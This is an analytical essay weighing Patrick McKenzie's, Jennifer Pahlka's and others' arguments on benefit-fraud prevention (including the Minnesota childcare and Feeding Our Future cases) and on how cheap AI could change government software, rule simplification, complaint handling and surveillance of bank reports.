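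If Farrell's figures are right, his argument is stronger than McKenzie's. Compliance can explain a high price but not a fourfold rise, and McKenzie largely concedes this when he recalls that contractors bid low in the hope of raising prices later. McKenzie suggests that agencies negotiate together. Farrell says many states didn't know what others paid until the *New York Times* published some of the prices, so sharing them would be a start.

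Doing the checks in-house is harder than Farrell suggests. He argues that the government already knows what employers pay, through the tax system. But employers report each worker's annual pay to the IRS after the year ends, while SNAP checks cover the last 30 days. The government would need more recent data from employers, which Equifax has.

### Stopping fraud before the money goes out

McKenzie's February 2026 essay, *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, draws on the payments industry to advise agencies on fraud. He accepts that industry's view that the right amount of fraud is above zero, because checks strict enough to stop all of it would drive away too many honest customers. But he thinks benefit programmes tolerate far too much, partly because they "pay and chase", which means paying claims first and trying to recover the money later if the claims prove fraudulent. By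 then the company that received the money often has no assets left.

McKenzie's best evidence concerns fraud in ambulance rides to dialysis under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. He reports that criminal prosecutions reduced the fraud by about 20 percent, while requiring approval before the ride reduced it immediately and permanently by 68 percent.

McKenzie argues that most of the money lost to fraud goes to professionals who run it as a business. Their firms share accountants, mailbox services and company registration agents, so an investigator who maps those links can find a whole network from one fraudulent firm. He says that with a language model, this now takes an afternoon. Frauds also grow implausibly fast. Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota charity that claimed to feed children during the pandemic, grew by 578 percent a year for two years, compared with 369 percent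 in Uber's best year.

People who run one fraud tend to start another. Banks keep lists of them, while a new programme officer assesses each applicant without knowing their history. McKenzie wants agencies to keep such records too, but one of his own examples, a childcare owner whose centre the state raided in 2022 without bringing charges, shows the risk. Although a bank can drop a customer on suspicion, a state that rejected applicants on suspicion would need a way for them to get wrong decisions corrected.

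The easiest check McKenzie suggests is to ask a business for a short phone video of its workplace. A real machine shop can film one in minutes, and someone with no special training can judge it. He grants that a video can be faked but thinks a fraudster with many lies to keep straight will struggle. AI makes videos easier to fake each year, so an unannounced visit is a better test.

He also recommends machine learning, in which software learns from past cases what honest and fraudulent claims look like. An agency has a great deal of data about honest users, which no fraudster can copy in full. But he offers no results from a benefit programme, and when fraud is rare, most of the claims a model flags can be honest. If 1 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90 percent of the frauds but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950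 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the flagged claims are honest. If half the claims were fraudulent, about 5 percent of the flagged claims would be honest.

How an agency treats flagged cases therefore matters as much as the model that flags them. McKenzie suggests that agencies look more closely at flagged cases and use a lighter process for everyone else, which would do little harm. The Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit claims with a model that treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The wider scandal, in which officials wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, brought down the government in January 2021.

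### How much fraud was there in Minnesota?

McKenzie wrote the essay after a YouTuber, Nick Shirley, filmed childcare centres in Minneapolis that seemed to have no children in them. McKenzie thought the journalism was poor but the conclusion was likely correct, because the state's own investigators had believed since 2019 that more than half of the money paid to childcare centres went to fraud. He argues that when fraud is that common, nobody should be surprised when someone finds an example.

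The audit McKenzie relies on does not establish his figure of one half. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Child Care Assistance Program* (2019) traces the figure to an email from the manager of the investigations unit. He had taken about 100 centres that worried his staff and counted every dollar they received in 2017, about $108 million, as fraud, because he thought the care was so bad that neither children nor taxpayers got what the state paid for. Some of his investigators gave lower numbers under oath or had no opinion, and the department's inspector general rejected the estimate. Prosecutors had proved $5 million to $6 million in fraud over several years. The auditor thought the true amount was higher but could not say by how much. McKenzie reports the manager's belief accurately but then treats it as an established fact.

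His claim that the checks were weak is better supported. Prosecutors told the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor that the paper sign-in sheets were "almost comical", and one centre billed for 837 children over 12 days when cameras had recorded 546. Investigators had to watch weeks of video to prove such overbilling. When the auditor asked them for solutions, they wanted tighter licensing and checks on bills before payment, not more investigators. McKenzie makes the same argument against pay-and-chase. A second audit that year also found the controls insufficient, according to the Associated Press' *Auditors Seek Stronger Controls for Child Care Aid Program*.

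Fraud in other Minnesota programmes has turned out to be very large. In May 2026 a court sentenced Aimee Bock, the leader of Feeding Our Future, to 500 months in prison for a $250 million scheme (IRS, *Feeding Our Future ringleader sentenced to 500 months*, 2026). By July the Department of Justice (2026) had counted 68 convictions, up from the 55 in McKenzie's essay. Fortune (2025) reported that a federal prosecutor alleged that half or more of $18 billion paid through 14 programmes since 2018 may have been stolen, but prosecutors have proved only a small part of that in court.

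State inspectors visited nine centres from the video and found them "operating as expected", though four were under investigation. VerBruggen notes in *Why the Fight Against Fraud Must Be Won* that at least two have since closed. Bruenig (2026) says in *The real reason behind Minnesota's Somali fraud scandal* that local reporters found that Shirley's claims about particular centres were wrong.

Many of the defendants in these cases were Somali immigrants, and McKenzie tells investigators to expect such clustering. Companies hire people their founders know, and criminals rely even more on family and community because they need partners who will stay loyal when facing prison. He adds that the victims of such frauds often come from the same community. Bruenig, who was not replying to McKenzie, thinks it is a mistake to focus on ethnicity. Bock, who led the biggest fraud, is white. Bruenig blames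 a system in which the state pays private companies to serve people and lets them keep whatever they do not spend, so they profit most when they provide no service at all.

These two explanations are compatible, since Bruenig explains why a programme is easy to defraud and McKenzie explains whom a fraudster recruits. McKenzie's point is useful once an investigator has found a ring, because its members' friends and relatives may be in it too. It is not a reason to suspect Somali childcare owners in general, since a few dozen criminals are a tiny part of a community of tens of thousands. McKenzie does not say otherwise, but he writes far more about officials who are too timid to investigate a minority than about the harm of investigating its innocent members.

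### Do stricter checks mean more paperwork?

McKenzie wants less fraud and fewer hurdles for applicants, and he thinks reducing fraud can lead to fewer hurdles. Many of the rules that applicants hate began as a legislature's reaction to a notorious theft. He argues that if agencies could show they had fraud under control, they could shorten applications and perhaps let more people qualify.

The two aims conflict least when the checks fall on companies, which is where he says most of the money goes. A state can count the children at a daycare centre without adding questions to families' applications. Louisiana gave its centres machines that scan a parent's finger at drop-off and pick-up. The state reported that thousands of "ghost children" then disappeared from the bills, though its auditor did not verify the number. Agencies can also use data instead of forms, as they did for the automatic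 Medicaid renewals.

Other measures against fraud do make it harder for honest people to get services. Requiring approval before a dialysis ride gives a sick person's doctor another form to fill in, and the 68 percent figure does not measure how many honest patients went without a ride. Stopping payments to a daycare on suspicion of fraud protects public money, but it may force an honest centre to close within weeks, leaving the parents who depend on it unable to go to work. Three of the daycares in Shirley's video have sued Minnesota, alleging that regulators paused them unfairly.

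The political half of McKenzie's bargain is less certain. An agency can add a fraud check by itself, but only legislators can repeal most of the questions on a form, and they would have to accept that more people would then claim benefits. Guarino describes how questions were added to the SNAP form for good reasons and stayed there because removing them was nobody's job.

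## What cheap AI could do for government and to it

Part of the work of clearing out old rules is reading, which has become very cheap. McKenzie uses the term "cheap cognition" for reading, writing and judgement that AI supplies at very low cost. He discusses what it could do to public institutions in the Complex Systems episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, which was online by 30 July 2026. Lovely is a journalist whose book argues for stopping the race to build human-level AI. McKenzie describes AI as a machine with a crank. Somebody pays for computing and turns the crank, and cognition comes out. Officials set up most public offices when every letter, search and line of code took a person's time, and he expects both trouble and benefits when that stops being true.

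### Cheap code and unwritten rules

In the Complex Systems episode with Farrell, released on 26 February 2026, McKenzie explained how a public payroll system comes to cost more than $100 million. It has hundreds of thousands of separate requirements. One of his examples is an option to print Chinese translations on the back of pay stubs, which the law requires but nobody mentions at the planning meeting. He said AI could not write programs like the payroll system, "at least not yet".

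By the summer he was telling Lovely that AI had taken over typing code and that the best engineers no longer read what it wrote. He added that models also do well at design when there is a standard pattern to follow. For example, a model asked to plan a medium-sized shopping website will produce the usual design, which is probably the right one.

The amount of code is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was. But public payroll has no standard pattern, because each government has its own pay rules. The nearest thing to a specification is usually the old payroll system. AI could translate that into a newer programming language, and an engineer who was unsure what the new version should do could run the old one to find out. This would preserve rules that nobody remembers, along with every mistake. If the Medicaid software that assessed households instead of individuals had been translated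 this way, it would still have cut off children who qualified. Where clerks have been correcting the old system's results by hand, the code does not contain the rules they apply.

Automated testing does not solve the problem of unwritten pay rules. McKenzie made a fantasy video game, with AI writing almost all the code, and then had an AI play it repeatedly and report any reaction that made no sense. If a player punches a diplomat and the diplomat thanks him for being a reliable partner, there is probably a bug. A tester can catch that with common sense, but cannot use common sense to work out what a Chicago city worker should earn on Good Friday. Somebody still has to find the side letter or negotiate a simpler rule, even when the code is nearly free.

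Governments may not pay less for software, either, even though AI makes code cheaper to write. Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America* and helped start the US Digital Service, says in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* that government contracts don't account for the fall in costs. She expects it to be decades before government pays less. Her timeline is a guess, and a state with its own engineers could get lower prices sooner, because they would know how few hours a change now takes.

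Approvals also take time. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains that the federal security law offers about 300 safeguards, from which a team is supposed to choose the relevant ones. In practice, officials who cannot judge which ones matter insist on all of them, which adds months or years. If writing code takes one year of a five-year project, generating the code instantly still leaves four years of other work.

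### Seven thousand pages of rules

Pahlka has more hope for AI as a way to simplify the rules themselves. New Jersey's unemployment insurance has 7,119 pages of active regulations. AI can map them and draft a shorter version, which her interviewer estimates would take people tens of thousands of hours. Pahlka points out that AI cannot get the shorter version passed, but she thinks nobody has really tested whether politicians would pass one, because nobody has been able to show them one.

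Some states have started using AI to find outdated provisions in their laws. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* reports that the university's RegLab has worked on this with New York, California and Maryland. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York then issued an executive order to state agencies based on the work, though an order to agencies does not itself repeal a rule.

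AI might also help officials show that a supposed rule does not exist. In UX Magazine's *Friction is the feature*, Pahlka discusses the tax agency's perhaps 60,000 fax machines. People who want to get rid of them run into a belief that a law forbids it, though nobody can find that law and Pahlka suspects there isn't one. If a model searched every statute and memo and found no such rule, an official could show that result to a nervous superior.

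Rules are harder to cut when somebody wants them. Pahlka says she used to believe that a bad rule would disappear once people saw how foolish it was, but now thinks there are "constituencies for every dumb thing". Legislators also write detailed rules because they cannot agree on a goal. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms, and another may want it to hold down costs. If they have agreed only on the rules, there is no agreed goal for AI to use in choosing which ones to cut.

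### A hundred thousand complaints

McKenzie is most enthusiastic about redress, getting a wrong decision corrected through a complaint, dispute or appeal. Years ago he wrote hundreds of unpaid letters to banks for customers with problems. Many of these fell under Regulation E, a federal rule that makes banks investigate disputed electronic payments by a deadline. He says a bank will usually act on a letter that cites the rule and counts the days, but many customers cannot write one.

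People now ask a chatbot to write their letters the way McKenzie, known online as patio11, would. He has received dozens of thank-you messages, including one from somebody appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI. People whose letters failed have less reason to write to him, so the messages do not show how often the method works. In the Complex Systems episode *Seeing like an outsider, with Yatharth*, recorded in 2024, he said an AI letter costs about a thousandth as much as one of his own and gets the same result. He also said he had not rigorously tested whether asking for his style works better than asking for a consumer lawyer's.

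The drawback, a point McKenzie credits to Dave Guarino, is that somebody has to answer all these letters. Guarino calls the offices where people contest decisions "adversarial touchpoints". If one of these offices can handle 1,000 complaints a month and receives 100,000, it would need 100 months, or more than eight years, to clear that one month's intake. If complaints kept arriving at that rate, the backlog after a year would be almost 1.2 million, and the last person in the queue would wait 99 years. To keep up, staff who used to spend an hour on each complaint would have 36 seconds.

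McKenzie's numbers are illustrative, and he does not name an office where complaints have risen a hundredfold. But a much smaller increase would also cause long delays. If complaints doubled to 2,000 a month, the queue would grow by 1,000 every month, and after a year a new complaint would wait a year.

In 2024 McKenzie expected county offices that hear property-tax appeals to be among the first in trouble, and thought somebody would soon sell AI-written appeals for $5. Earlier computer-generated appeals were easy to reject because they all looked alike, but AI can make every letter different. By his account, Congress let credit bureaus ignore some disputes written from a template. If a new rule excluded letters written by computer, a human could review and sign each one.

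Some of the extra complaints would come from people the agency was already wronging. A small complaints desk can be enough partly because many people with a good case never write in, just as a long application form holds down the cost of a benefit. Institutions can handle enormous numbers of complaints if they have to, as banks do. McKenzie said on Complex Systems in January 2026 that the Regulation E process handles more than 100 million a year, far more than the courts do. But banks can pay for more staff out of revenue, while a county office has to ask for a bigger budget.

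Agencies could use AI to sort the letters. If 20,000 people complain about the same software error, a model can group their complaints so that one repair might settle them all. AI could also free staff for the difficult cases. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* (2025), Pahlka says that people who went into social services to help others spend their time on paperwork, and she would like AI to let them talk to their clients instead. But an agency that only wanted to reduce its backlog could just as easily use AI to write refusals.

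Comments on proposed regulations are harder to deal with than complaints. US agencies must invite public comment on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel argues that because a detailed comment took a lot of work to write, officials could infer that the sender probably had something at stake and something worth saying. AI makes such comments easy to write, so officials can no longer infer this. If they respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop sending them. Fake comments were common before modern AI. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated.

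Staff at a complaints desk can check a polished letter against their own records to see whether a payment arrived, but officials have no records to check a company's estimate of what a future rule will cost against.

### Four million bank reports

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, when a transaction meets legal criteria for suspicion. FinCEN receives about four million of these reports a year. McKenzie told Lovely that nobody reads 99.99 percent of them, and that AI could now read them all.

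He worries more broadly about the end of practical obscurity, the protection people get when information about them exists but is too much trouble to find. He once asked a model for every controversial thing he had ever said, and it found a 2003 interview with a student newspaper that he had forgotten. He also says a journalist had every episode of Hillary Clinton's podcast transcribed for less than a dollar.

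The 99.99 percent figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that people read only 400 suspicious activity reports a year. McKenzie says that agents at ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, search the FinCEN database a million times a year. If only one search in a thousand led an agent to open a report, ICE agents alone would open 1,000 a year.

The figure of a million searches is also old. It comes from an article in ICE's magazine that McKenzie, in his notes to the episode, describes as a 20-year-old document, although the episode's introduction uses the present tense. The article is about another kind of report, which banks file on large cash transactions whether or not they look suspicious. It does suggest that agents use the database to look up people who already interest them, so most reports may well go unread until such a search.

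Reading them all would not have been very expensive even without AI. At ten minutes each, four million reports take about 667,000 hours, which is a year's work for 333 people. If each person costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is $50 million. If an AI model processes 3,000 tokens per report (tokens are the word fragments that AI companies charge for) at $5 per million tokens, the total is $60,000. But the federal government could have found $50 million if it had wanted to, so the cost of reading each report once was probably never what stopped it.

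The bigger change is that officials could afford to reread every report whenever they had a new question. At the current rate, twenty years would produce 80 million reports. Reading them by hand would take about 6,700 people one year and cost $1 billion, while the model would do it for $1.2 million. An official could ask which customers seem to belong to a particular church, and a week later ask something else. McKenzie, who is Catholic, says some of his own transactions would reveal his religion.

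Investigators would still be scarce. If the model flagged one report in a hundred and each lead took a week to check, a year's leads would keep 800 investigators busy, more than twice as many people as it would take to read the reports. Many of the leads would be false, as they were when machine learning was used to detect benefit fraud. These limits make mass prosecution unlikely, but they do little to protect a person whom officials already want to punish. McKenzie imagines officials asking the model for anything they can use against "Bob", and investigating him would take only one person.

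He warns that surveillance will improve in this way without another vote or much more money. He is probably right, since the government already has the data and the power to search it. An officer who wants a warrant has to write down reasons and get a judge to sign, while a database search takes seconds. Lovely also points out that agencies can buy information from data brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and he mentions proposals to require a warrant for these purchases.

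AI could also make it cheaper for agencies to supervise their agents' searches. McKenzie guesses that agencies put less effort into reviewing searches than into making them. A model could read the log of every search and flag an agent who seems to be looking up an ex-girlfriend.

### Do regulators need to understand AI?

McKenzie told Lovely that even the people in Washington who favour regulation often do not understand AI and may not be willing to learn. He finds it incoherent to say that AI will do great harm but is not worth the effort to understand. He says he has "slightly more than zero worry" about AI causing human extinction in the near term and thinks society should invest tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in addressing the risk. He discloses that the venture capital firm a16z, which helps fund a political committee involved in AI policy, now produces his podcast, though he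 says it has no editorial influence.

Lovely replied that politicians have never been experts in everything they legislate on, so they call witnesses and commission reports. He doubted that the politicians who regulated nuclear power understood fission very well, but said their rules made it very safe. McKenzie answered that nuclear regulators at least accepted that the industry should exist, whereas many people who want to regulate technology companies would prefer that those companies didn't exist. He weakened this reply in his notes by repeating the joke that the nuclear regulator could have behaved much the same way for 40 years if it had really been trying to freeze the industry.

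Lovely is right about legislators. Congress didn't need to understand fission because it set up an agency whose staff did. But that example also supports McKenzie's demand for expertise, because someone in government has to be able to tell whether a company's answer is true.

Expertise does not settle how much risk to accept, though. McKenzie thinks the country largely gave up on nuclear energy because of a few accidents, and that this did great harm. Lovely would stop the companies trying to build human-level AI but encourage tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. McKenzie points out that knowledge of proteins can also help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator would need technical knowledge to see that danger, but deciding what to do about it would also take political judgement.

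### Busier or better?

Broughel's main objection applies to almost everything agencies might do with AI. The legal scholar Nick Caputo argues that AI could make bureaucracy more capable and its reasoning easier to inspect. Broughel responds that Caputo explains how agencies could produce more but leaves out what their officials are trying to achieve. If officials make a decision first and write the justification afterwards, AI will help them write a more impressive justification, and government would do more work without improving.

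This fits McKenzie's picture of Bob, the administrator who gains nothing when a system works. Early experience fits it too. According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), DOGE's AI push had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation. But this is weak evidence about what a well-run agency could do, because the tools have improved a great deal since then and DOGE cut the resources of the digital team it replaced.

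Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' decisions, which would give officials a reason to make better ones. That should work where there is something to check. The Medicaid directors who saw where people were dropping out could fix the problem, and several did. It is harder to check whether an agency's stated reasons were its real ones if nobody wrote the real ones down.

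Pahlka agrees with Broughel that the main limits are political, but also worries that agencies will be too timid to use AI at all. In her 2024 essay, an official tells health researchers that certain programmes may not use "algorithms", which would rule out basic mathematical analysis. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, seemed to require that people be able to opt out of even this use. Pahlka accepts that government needs some limits on AI, but thinks having staff who are competent to use it matters more.

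AI could even weaken the case for the simpler rules she wants. If AI assistants can answer 200 questions for applicants in a minute, and agency software can apply all 7,119 pages, fewer people will have a reason to demand a shorter form.
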